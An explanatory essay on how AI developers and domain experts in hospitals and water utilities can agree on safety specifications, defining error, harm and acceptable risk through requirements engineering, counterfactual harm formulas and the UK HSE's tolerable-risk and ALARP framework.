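# Shared safety specifications between AI developers and domain experts in high-stakes sectors

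## Who has to agree, on what, and in which basic terms

A shared safety specification is a set of safety requirements that the developers of an AI system and the professionals in the sector that uses it can both read, apply and check. Engineers wrote safety requirements for machines long before anyone put AI into hospitals or water plants, and that older practice supplies most of the vocabulary. AI makes the job harder because part of the system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, so no one can find out what it will do just by reading its code. Developers and professionals have to agree in advance on what the system may and may not do, using words such as "harm" and "acceptable error" that each profession already uses in its own way.

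Suppose a hospital wants a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) to draft discharge summaries. These are letters in which hospital doctors tell a patient's family doctor what they did and what treatment should follow. The hospital's contract with the developer contains the sentence "the system shall not cause harm through unacceptable error". In a trial of 200 drafts, staff find errors in three. Two give the wrong ward, and the third leaves out that the doctors had stopped the patient's blood thinner after a bleed.

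The developer's engineer, the clinician and the hospital's safety officer could all have signed the sentence in good faith, but they read it differently. The engineer takes "unacceptable" to mean an error rate above the agreed limit of 2 drafts in 100, so the model passes with 3 in 200. The clinician looks at how serious each error is. Two are a nuisance, but the third is an omission that could kill someone and that no competent junior doctor would have made, so the model fails on that one draft. The safety officer, who keeps the record of hazards and the measures against them, focuses on the word "cause". A doctor signs every summary before it goes out, so a draft by itself harms nobody. He will neither pass nor fail the system until someone has measured how often a tired doctor notices a missing line.

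The same thing happens at a water-treatment plant, also invented, where a model recommends chlorine doses and an operator accepts or changes them. Too little chlorine leaves microbes alive, while too much spoils the taste and adds to chemical by-products that regulators limit to protect long-term health. A developer who reports an average error of 0.1 milligrams per litre has treated errors in either direction alike. The plant's process engineer would treat them differently, because she can tolerate a week of slightly high doses, but an hour of low ones after a storm may be an emergency.

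### The parties and what each of them knows

The developer is the organisation that builds or adapts the AI system. Its staff know what data went into training, which cases the tests hardly covered and how far an update can shift the outputs. They usually don't know the daily conditions where the system is used, such as how a hospital ward runs at night. The deployer, here the hospital or the water utility, knows those conditions, who signs what and which other software feeds the model. Domain experts are professionals in the sector, such as clinicians and process engineers, who know which errors matter and which exceptions the written procedures leave out. Most of them work for the deployer, but they may want different things from the contract than its managers do. For example, a clinician may be concerned about a danger to patients while a manager wants a shorter queue for beds.

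A regulator sees incident reports from many sites and manufacturers and can restrict a product's use, but it seldom sees any one site closely. Patients and the people who drink the water bear the risk. Patients also know whether they understood the letter they received and whether they would rather have waited an hour for one that a doctor wrote.

Interviews with people who build medical AI together suggest that different professions start with very different expectations. In *We'll have to see how it works*, Henkin, Remfry and colleagues interviewed 13 members of three British research consortia in early 2023. The consortia were developing algorithms for patients with several long-term conditions. One data scientist was happy for colleagues to show each other fifteen variants of a clustering (a sorting of patients into similar groups) but cringed when they did so in front of clinicians,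 who wanted to hear which one to use. A statistician expected a protocol fixed in advance and a single set of results. A clinician described hopes for AI that went well beyond what the project could deliver.

The sample is small and leans towards data science, and most of the work was research that had not reached patient care, so the study is better evidence of different habits than of danger. Henkin and colleagues also did not interview any of the patients or members of the public whom the consortia paid as advisers, though they did interview the staff who coordinated that advice.

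### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers divide the path to an injury into a hazard, a hazardous situation and harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation begins when the hazard reaches someone it could injure. Harm is the bad outcome, and people disagree about which outcomes count. In the hospital, the hazard is a draft that omits the instruction to stop the blood thinner. The hazardous situation begins when a doctor signs the draft and the family doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and the harm is a second bleed. At the water plant, the hazard is a recommended dose too low for the incoming water. The hazardous situation begins when under-treated water enters the mains, and the harm is an outbreak of stomach illness.

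A process engineer might object that the real hazard is the microbes in the river and that the low dose is a failing barrier. Either version of the chain works, but the parties have to use the same one, or each will think the other has left something out.

The chain also explains why the safety officer cared about the signature. Suppose 1 draft in 200 lacks a vital instruction, the signing doctor misses 1 such gap in 4, and 1 in 10 of the letters sent with a gap leads to an injury. Then 1 discharge in 8,000 ends in harm (1/200 × 1/4 × 1/10). Now suppose that after months of good drafts, doctors begin to skim them and miss 3 gaps in 4. Harm triples to 3 discharges in 8,000, even though the model's error rate hasn't changed.

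So error and harm need separate terms. An error is an output that differs from what it should have been. A failure occurs when the system in use does not deliver what people need from it. A wrong ward name is an error that harms nobody, and if the doctor corrects it before signing, it causes no failure either.

Harm can also happen without an error. Chlorine at the levels in drinking water is safe to drink but dangerous in the water used for kidney dialysis, so clinics filter it out. If a clinic's filter wears out, a correct dose of chlorine at the water treatment plant can injure a patient. The parties can also disagree about whether an error occurred. If a nurse mistypes a dose into the record and the draft repeats it, the developer, who tests drafts against the record, counts no error, but the clinician counts a serious one because the patient should take a different dose.

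### Sensitivity, specificity and the false alarm

Suppose the chlorine model also sounds an alarm when it predicts under-treated water. Over 100 hours, the plant's laboratory found 10 hours of under-treated water and 90 good hours. The alarm sounded in 8 of the 10 bad hours, so its sensitivity, the share of real problems it detects, is 8 in 10. It gave false alarms in 9 of the 90 good hours and stayed silent in the other 81, so its specificity, the share of problem-free cases in which it stays silent, is 9 in 10.

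A developer and an operator can calculate different false-alarm rates from the same results, and both can be correct. The developer divides the 9 false alarms by the 90 good hours and gets 10 per cent. The operator, who has to get up for every alarm, divides the 9 false alarms by all 17 alarms and gets more than half. If a contract capped the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent without defining it, they would probably disagree about whether the system complied.

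The gap widens as problems become rarer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, if 10 of 1,000 hours are bad, there are 8 true alarms and 99 false ones. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) lists control of the false-positive rate among the practical requirements for medical AI, because staff stop responding to alarms that are mostly wrong (alarm fatigue).

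### Requirement, specification and domain assumptions

In the 1990s the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out a distinction that fits these disputes well. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had sorted out such basic questions as who controls what. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, define a requirement as a relationship that people want to hold in the world around the machine. A specification describes what the machine must do at the point where it meets that world. Domain assumptions connect the two: they are statements about the world that hold whatever the machine does. With R for the requirement, S for the specification and E for the assumptions about the environment, the parties need to show that

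E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from E and S together, with no further knowledge of the world.

Their worked example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer's first requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer can't detect entries or make anyone pay, but it can sense coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Each entry requires a push first, so if pushes never exceed coins, entries can't either. The computer therefore has to lock the barrier after the last paid push and before the next push. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before anyone can push again, so the specification is to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the last paid push.

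Suppose the damper leaks and the barrier returns to its home position in 400 milliseconds. A computer that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but people get in without paying.

Jackson and Zave give three rules for telling a specification from a requirement, and each of them catches something a hospital might plausibly write into a contract with a developer:

- A specification mentions only things the machine can sense or affect directly. "No patient shall bleed because of a missing instruction" breaks this rule, since the model never meets the patient.
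- It constrains only what the machine controls. "A doctor shall check every draft" is a demand on the doctor.
- It depends on the past and never on the future. "Omit nothing that later turns out to matter" gives the developer nothing to build.

These are still sensible things to want, and they belong in R. The doctor's check belongs in E instead once the hospital has made sure it happens.

At the water plant, R is that nobody drinks under-treated water. S might be that the model recommends the dose given by the plant's dosing table for the measured flow and water quality, to within 0.1 milligrams per litre. E then includes that the sensors are accurate, that the operator sets the pump to the recommended dose, and that the water spends at least 30 minutes in the contact tank. Suppose the utility drains half the tank for cleaning, so the water passes through in 15 minutes. Every recommendation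 still satisfies S, but live microbes reach the mains because the chlorine has too little time to kill them.

The process engineer knows about the cleaning, but the developer may not. For this kind of reason, *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) recommends writing E down and checking it with domain experts. It adds that E has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict. The doctors who begin to skim are an example.

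A landing at Warsaw in September 1993, now taught in university courses, shows the pattern with lives at stake. In the version taught in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020), the requirement is that reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after touchdown, be available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The specification makes it available when the wheel sensors send pulses, on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway.

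The real logic was a little different. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers would deploy only when the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed. The ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The pilots, who had been warned of a sudden change of wind, came in fast and banked to the right. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds, the crew could deploy neither device and had no way to override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

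The braking logic worked as designed, but it relied on the false assumption that an aircraft on the runway has both shock absorbers compressed. The case is a good illustration but weaker proof than the classroom version suggests, because the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the design features as something that also affected the crew's actions. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, still sees good reason to think that most software failures have causes other than a program departing from its specification.

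When E and S together don't yield R, Atlee and colleagues list three options: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions and prove that they hold, or weaken the requirement in consultation with the customer. At the water plant, these could mean feeding the tank's volume to the model, forbidding cleaning while the model is in use, or accepting a short period of weaker treatment with a notice to boil water. The developer can carry out the first, the utility decides on the second, and the third needs agreement from the regulator and arguably the public.

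A learned component puts S itself in doubt, because good test scores don't show that a model obeys even a simple rule. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained four types of model on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict a person's risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over a longer period can't be lower than over a shorter one. Two of the model types, including neural networks, broke that rule at least once for over 99 per cent of patients, and the other two did so for around 20 per cent. The type with the fewest violations also scored lowest on the usual measure of accuracy at five years. Giunchiglia and colleagues concede that the direct effect on patients would probably be limited here, and they point to model designs that satisfy the rule from the start. But those designs need someone to state the rule first, and most rules that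 matter in a hospital have to come from a clinician.

### Fixing what a word refers to

None of this reasoning holds if the parties mean different things by the words in R, S and E. Jackson asks for each basic term to have a designation, a plain rule for recognising the thing in the world. "Mother" is unsuitable because it leaves stepmothers and adoptive mothers in doubt, but "genetic mother" is clear enough for most purposes. Some everyday words are too vague to be basic terms. In an airline's system, for example, it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a "flight", so Jackson replaces the word with "trip", which he defines using one take-off and the next landing of the same plane.

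At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control-panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson argues that the mistake was easy to make because "valve shut" had no explicit designation.

He also says that when nobody has written designations, readers guess what a term means from ordinary language, then adjust the guess until the document's statements are true under it. As a result, they reinterpret statements they should object to. I think this is the best available explanation of how an engineer, a clinician and a safety officer could all accept the hospital's sentence about harm and unacceptable error.

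A designation for one small part of it might read, "A summary omits a medicine if the medicine is on the patient's chart at discharge and the summary does not name it." The clinician can see at once that this does not cover the blood thinner, because the doctors had already taken it off the chart.

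## What counts as harm

Harm is harder to define than an error such as omitting a medicine from a summary, because two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether anyone was harmed. They may count different losses. A clinician may think mainly of injuries, while a patient may also remember a frightening night alone. They may also compare the outcome with different alternatives, such as what a human doctor would have done or what would have happened without treatment.

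Lawmakers also need a definition of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for its AI Act. The Commission reported that stakeholders wanted the term defined.

### Which losses count

Some recent work on clinical AI defines safety through error rates, with little reference to harm. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, describe operational safety as "an ability to meet pre-specified reliability levels". For a system that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer, clinicians set one target for the share of positive results that must be right and another for the share of negative results. A program then searches past cases for a high score above which the first target is met and a low score below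 which the second is met. The system may act alone on cases above the high cut-off or below the low one, and a radiologist must review those in between.

Kim and colleagues used 1,000 past cases to test two systems that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. One system did better on the usual measure of accuracy, the chance that a random cancer case gets a higher score than a random healthy one (0.928 against 0.882). But the other system could rule out 290 cases without missing a cancer, while the first could rule out only 167. A hospital that wants to reduce its radiologists' workload without missing cancers might therefore prefer the system with the lower accuracy score.

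The result is less certain than it seems. Finding no missed cancers in 290 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1 in 100 (a common approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases). Kim and colleagues also chose the cut-offs on the same cases they used to compare the systems, and they warn that targets this strict depend on a few extreme scores.

This approach counts both a missed cancer and a needless recall as wrong results. It counts a woman's distress at the recall only if someone gives that distress a value, which the method allows but doesn't require.

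*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) defines sociotechnical harm very broadly, as "any adverse, negative, or ill effect or impact" of medical AI on a person or on society, whether physical, psychological, social, cultural or ethical. This includes harm from a system that works as intended. For example, a robot that sorts emergency patients by urgency might fail someone with a strong accent or a speech impediment.

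In late 2024, the researchers put the idea to 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. The participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all 20 raised concerns, such as losing control over their own care, discrimination, privacy, and exclusion because of language, disability or cost. However, the researchers had explained the concept before asking about it, so we can't infer from these responses how much people worry unprompted.

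A definition this broad is a good checklist for a first meeting between a developer and a hospital, but it would be a poor contract term because no developer could show that a discharge-summary model has no ill effect on anyone.

People who might use or build such systems tend to name more specific losses. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews held in 2019 with 26 people about an AI-based infusion pump in an English intensive care unit: four former patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people who worked in regulation or standards. The example patient was a 68-year-old with diabetes and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) who needs insulin. The researchers compared today's manual pump with one that checks and programs itself, and with another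 that adjusts the dose on its own within set limits.

In every group, some people thought AI could reduce errors. All four patients said they valued the nurses' company, and one said they would feel lost with only machines, even knowing the machines were doing a good job. An intensive care nurse doubted that the pump would save nurses more than a few seconds, because they look the patient over while they adjust it. Other staff feared that colleagues would lose skills or stop questioning the machine. One nurse asked who would be accountable at a coroner's inquest if a patient died and the pump had given no warning. A participant from regulation wanted to know the rates of false positives and false negatives, and the consequences of each.

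The patients' point is the hardest to fit into a specification based on errors, because a pump could give every dose correctly and the patient could still be left alone for hours.

Developers turn out to have a fairly wide view of harm too. Nichol and colleagues (2023), in *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, interviewed 40 people at 15 US organisations that build predictive models for health care, such as models that forecast which patients will return to hospital. Only four of the 40 had medical degrees. The harms they named fell into three groups:

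- harm to individuals, through breaches of privacy or through care that goes to people who don't need it and misses people who do
- harm to social groups, for example when a model predicts the cost of care instead of the need for it and so steers help away from people who already get less
- harm to the health system, through doctors' fading skills, alarm fatigue, and money that might have done more good elsewhere

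The developers disagreed much more about who should prevent these harms. Some described their own design choices that could help, while others expected the clinician to act as the safeguard. Few knew much about the relevant regulation.

The interviews in these studies can't support the conclusion that developers rely on clinicians, clinicians fear the blame, and the public looks to regulators (as most participants in Townsend and colleagues' study did). Nichol and colleagues did not interview a comparison group of clinicians or design their study to measure how common a view was. Sujan and colleagues used one topic guide for all four groups, but the groups were tiny. If only half of intensive care patients cared strongly about human company, all four patients in a sample of four would still say so 1 time in 16. The staff and patients also came from a single hospital, and both teams did their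 interviews before language models began to draft clinical text.

Such interviews can show that a concern exists and that a draft specification has left it out. If one nurse mentions time at the bedside, that is enough to add it to the list of concerns, but five developers are too few to show that developers in general overlook it. To find out whether developers and clinicians differ, researchers would have to ask both groups to rate the same cases, with enough people in each group to account for clinicians' disagreements with one another about severity.

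### Worse off than what?

A complete list of losses still leaves open what to compare them with. On the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted in philosophy, an event harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned the account into a formula. The paper starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients and two treatments for it. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20.

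Out of 100 patients, treatment 1 cures 60, and half of the remaining 40 recover unaided, so 80 survive. Treatment 2 also leaves 80 survivors, so a developer who looked only at survival could not tell the treatments apart. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without treatment. Treatment 2 is a drug that kills 20 patients, and about 10 of them would have lived without treatment, assuming the drug is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered on their own as those who would not.

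The formula for the harm that an action did in a particular case is

h = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action, x is the patient's background and y is the outcome. ā is the default action used for comparison, and y\* is an outcome that the default might have produced. U measures how good an outcome is for the patient. P(y\* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y\* for this patient, given what actually happened to her, and the sum runs over every possible y\*. The "max" replaces negative values with zero, so one patient's gain can't cancel out another's loss.

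Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, with no treatment as the default. A patient who died after treatment 2 would have had a 1 in 2 chance of surviving without treatment, so the harm to her is 0.5. Since 1 in 5 patients given treatment 2 dies, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0.

The same method gives an expected benefit of 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the average gain over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. They let the decision-maker subtract a penalty, λ × h, from the value of each outcome, and treatment 1 then scores higher for any λ above zero.

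They also applied the method to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, based on randomised trial data. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the average effect by only 2 per cent. This result was calculated from a model, not observed in patients, but it suggests that harm can sometimes be avoided with little loss of benefit.

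This is hard to put in a specification, partly because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. If a trial finds that 50 per cent of patients survive without a treatment and 80 per cent survive with it, anywhere from 0 to 20 of every 100 treated patients could be people who died but would have lived without it. To narrow that range, the parties need a causal model of how the treatment works, which has to come largely from domain experts.

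Richens and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid the problem by finding a better way to score outcomes. They prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will favor needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. They don't show that a hospital is likely to encounter such a change.

### Defaults and backup causes

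The formula's result depends on the default action. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default to judge what a medicine did, and standard clinical practice to judge whether a decision was negligent.

Beckers and colleagues object that measuring harm against a default action can miss real harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes the usual drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took the default action. The water plant could have the same problem. If the default is to follow the plant's dosing table, a model that always does so counts as harmless by definition, even when the table is wrong for the incoming water.

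They propose a default level of well-being instead. By their definition, an event harms a person if the outcome is worse for her than the default and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The case of the patient with the allergy meets both conditions if the default is her health before she took the drug.

The default level also separates harm from a failure to help. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default level, and they see it as an advantage that people can disagree about it openly. A hospital and a developer can use the definition to identify what they need to negotiate, but they still have to agree on the level themselves.

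Their other main objection concerns backup causes. Suppose a draft summary omits the instruction to stop the blood thinner, so the family doctor renews the prescription and the patient bleeds. Suppose also that the pharmacy had not updated its list and would have sent the drug even if the doctor had cancelled it. The patient would have bled either way, so on the simple counterfactual account the omission did not harm her. The pharmacy has an excuse too, since it filled a valid prescription.

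Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Beckers and colleagues handle it by holding some facts fixed. The pharmacy's mistake played no part in what actually happened, so they keep it that way and change only the draft. The patient then stops taking the drug and doesn't bleed, which makes the omission a cause. This matters in hospitals because they rely on several layers of checks, and under the simple account, a fault in one layer could keep faults in the others from counting as causes.

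Richens and colleagues handle preemption with a more general version of their formula, which counts only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues reply that this version gives no method for choosing the paths. Richens and colleagues argue in turn that the definition Beckers and colleagues propose sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful, and is too hard to compute for something like a continuous range of doses. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is intractable in general, but expect real disputes to involve few variables.

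The parties also have to agree on which alternatives were available. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path, 8 seconds away. Its design standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert him and steers into the safety fence, injuring him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, which would have injured Bob more severely, the manufacturer can argue that the car was right to cause the smaller harm. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. Both sides can accept the same definition of harm and the same facts about the crash, yet reach different verdicts because only Bob counts alerting him as an available option.

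The table compares four of these definitions on five matters that a hospital or utility might want a specification to cover. A near miss is an error that could have led to harm but didn't. Most entries are inferences from the definitions, which seldom mention these matters by name.

| Definition | Core idea | Psychological harm | Unfair treatment | Lost service | Near misses | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
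| Operational safety (Kim and colleagues) | "an ability to meet pre-specified reliability levels" | Only if someone gives it a value | No, the error rates pool all patients | No | Yes, a wrong result counts even if nobody suffers | No |
| Sociotechnical harm (Townsend and colleagues) | "any adverse, negative, or ill effect or impact" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if anyone suffers from it | No, they have a separate term for the risk of harm | Not named, but its ill effects would count |
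| Counterfactual harm (Richens and colleagues) | Well-being lost compared with a default action | Yes, if U includes it | Only if the person ends up worse off than under the default | Yes, if the default would have kept the service running | Only in advance, as expected harm | Yes, whatever the motive |
| Causal harm (Beckers and colleagues) | An event causes an outcome below a default level | Yes, if the measure of well-being includes it | Yes, if the default is what other people receive | Yes, if people can rightly expect the service | No | Yes, whatever the motive |

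### Four hard cases

Beckers and colleagues describe a system that is better overall than doctors at finding brain tumours on scans. It overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. Her family points out that a doctor would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

Suppose that among 1,000 patients with operable tumours, doctors would find 900 tumours and the system finds 950. The system's 50 misses include 20 tumours that doctors would have found. The system harms 20 patients and benefits 70 if the default is a doctor's reading, but harms nobody if the default is the hospital's policy. If every patient has a right to expect the hospital to find an operable tumour, all 50 patients whose tumours were missed may have a claim. The 20 are easy to count, unlike the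 deaths in the treatment example, because a doctor and the system can read the same scan. A specification could require the developer to report how many tumours the system misses that doctors would have found, as well as its overall accuracy.

Treatment 2 cuts deaths from 50 in 100 patients to 20, but the drug itself kills those 20. It would still pass a specification that considers only mortality. The simple counterfactual formula attributes only 10 of the 20 deaths to the treatment, because the other 10 patients would have died of the disease anyway. Beckers and colleagues' definition, with survival as the default level, counts all 20. A contract that uses the phrase "deaths caused by the treatment" should therefore define which count applies.

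When treatment 1 is available, the choice is easy. If treatment 2 is the only option, a strong aversion to harm leads to more deaths. For every 100 patients, treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. A hospital that gives harm more than four times the weight of benefit would withhold it, and 30 more patients would die.

Suppose that the chlorine model recommends slightly high doses for a week. The water is safe but tastes bad, and a million customers each spend a pound on bottled water. Under a definition limited to injuries, no one has been harmed, but on the counterfactual account, a million people have each suffered a very small harm. The utility could dispute this if it can argue that customers should expect the taste to vary, which would lower Beckers and colleagues' default level.

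The formula covers one person at a time, so the parties must decide separately whether to add these losses together. If they do, and losing a pound is one hundred-thousandth as bad as dying, the week of bad water counts as ten deaths. The utility should then prefer an outbreak that kills nine people, which few process engineers would accept. But if small losses never count, the developer has no reason to prevent them, and Townsend and colleagues warn that small harms can build up across many systems. The parties could instead set one limit for injuries and another for the total hours of poor or lost service. They would still have to look for customers whose loss isn't small, such as someone who needs tap water for kidney dialysis at home.

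Finally, suppose a doctor signs a draft summary that wrongly says a patient is allergic to penicillin. Nobody has prescribed the patient anything since, so the error has caused no harm yet, but its expected harm is above zero. If 1 such patient in 10 needs penicillin before anyone corrects the record, and 1 in 50 of those does badly on the substitute, then 1 false entry in 500 ends in injury. A hospital that asks staff to report errors, rather than only harm, can correct the record before a patient suffers.

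The answer changes if the false entry says that she is dependent on alcohol. She might mind having that in her record even if no one ever reads it. Whether this already counts as harm depends on whose preferences U represents. Beckers and colleagues usually use those of the affected person, but they allow exceptions, such as using a parent's preferences to judge whether a child without ice cream has been harmed. If the hospital and the developer use the patient's preferences, the entry harmed her as soon as it went into the record. If they use the hospital's, and the hospital cares only about her treatment, the entry is still just a hazard.

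## What makes an error acceptable

Even if a hospital and a developer agree on what counts as harm, they still have to decide how much risk of it to accept, because every discharge-summary model makes some errors. At least four tests of acceptability are common, and the same model can pass one and fail another.

Suppose a model drafts letters for a hospital's doctors, and 1 draft in 200 leaves out a vital instruction. The doctors make this mistake in 1 letter in 100, and the contract allows it in 1 in 500. For £5,000 a year, the developer could add a program that compares each draft with the patient's chart and catches most of the omissions. The model saves each doctor an hour a day.

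| Test | Who tends to use it | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than current human practice | Clinicians, who know that colleagues slip too | Pass, since 1 in 200 is better than 1 in 100 |
| Below a fixed limit | Developers and contract managers, who need a number to test against, and regulators of drinking water | Fail, since 1 in 200 is worse than 1 in 500 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Safety engineers in British industry and the inspectors who check their work | Fail until the developer adds the checking program |
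| Benefit greater than risk | Regulators and manufacturers of medical devices | Probably a pass, if doctors spend the hour on patients |

Tests for acceptable error do not correspond neatly to professions. British law requires the benefits of a medical device to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable risks. But at a February 2025 workshop held by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces that law, participants also discussed fixed limits on hallucinations, content that a language model produces without support from its sources or the facts. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* records the suggestion that manufacturers could set a maximum percentage of hallucinations before approval and monitor it afterwards.

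### Tolerable risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, combines several tests in one framework. The framework grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to HSE, he wanted "the opinion of the public" to underlie the evaluation of risk.

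HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three criteria that regulators use and finds each inadequate on its own. An equity criterion sets a maximum risk for everyone, but it can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. A utility criterion weighs the cost of a precaution against the injuries it prevents, but sets no upper limit on anyone's risk. A technology criterion requires state-of-the-art precautions whatever the circumstances, so a furniture factory would have to be as clean as one that makes medicines.

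HSE's framework uses all three and divides risk into three regions. For the risk of death, it suggests these boundaries:

- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have no choice about the risk. HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it.
- **Tolerable:** between those limits and 1 in a million a year. People put up with such risks for the sake of the benefits, but they expect the organisation responsible to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable and to review it periodically.
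- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million a year. HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions, unless reasonably practicable ones are available.

HSE did not write these limits for medical care, but they show that whether a risk is acceptable can depend on whose risk the parties calculate. In the earlier example, 1 discharge in 8,000 ended in injury because of a missing instruction. If 1 in 10 of those injuries is fatal, the risk of death is 1 in 80,000 per discharge. A patient who leaves hospital once a year would be in the tolerable region. Someone with a chronic illness who leaves ten times a year faces an annual risk of 1 in 8,000, which is in the unacceptable region, but an average over all patients would not show this.

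HSE calls its boundaries guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense" and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice. Even in construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often matters more than these limits. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, below the broadly acceptable line, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who endangered their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

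For a major industrial site, HSE also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit rests on a political judgement. Parliament had discussed the risk from the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers decided that after improvements it was just tolerable.

### As low as reasonably practicable

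In the tolerable region, an organisation has to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the organisation must adopt a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it saved five workers from bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

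ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a second check by a pharmacist would cost a hospital £200,000 a year and prevent injuries that it values at £150,000. Ordinary analysis would reject the check because the cost exceeds the benefit, but under ALARP the hospital has to adopt it unless it can show that a cost one-third above the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE offers no simple formula for this, but the larger the initial risk, the more the cost can exceed the benefit before it counts as grossly disproportionate.

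Inspectors usually avoid the calculation by asking whether an organisation follows recognised good practice. A new technology may have none, in which case HSE expects people to follow existing good practice where it applies, then compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. A hospital that introduces a drafting model may have to do the same. HSE also warns that some harm will still occur when a risk is ALARP. Clinicians and developers should both understand this before they put the term in a contract.

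A test that relies heavily on judgement can also make people too cautious. In November 2025, a British government taskforce blamed the erosion of ALARP for the steadily rising cost of nuclear facilities. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* describes a company that rejected a cheaper and faster construction method, partly because it thought the regulator would object. The regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked. One anecdote can't show how common this is, but a developer and a hospital could easily make the same mistake. The taskforce wanted the government, rather than individual regulators, to define tolerable risk. In March 2026, ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how the nuclear sector interprets the framework.

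### The argument for the human comparator

Clinicians often find it more natural to compare a system with themselves. The expert committee that advises the AI Airlock, MHRA's scheme for testing AI medical devices with their manufacturers, discussed how accurate automated transcription should be. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), some members thought it might need to make fewer than 1 error in 100. Clinicians acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee 99 per cent accuracy in their own transcription, and that people can often judge an error's severity only afterwards. MHRA concluded that current practice should inform the comparison, and the discussion led to a proposal to combine the frequency of errors with their severity.

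The full argument for the human comparator needs four premises:

1. The hospital already accepts the errors that its doctors make.
2. It can measure the doctors' errors and the model's errors in the same way.
3. At the same error rate, the model's errors do no more damage than the doctors' errors.
4. It would be unfair to ask more of a machine than of a person who does the same work.

It follows that the hospital should accept a model that makes errors no more often than its doctors do.

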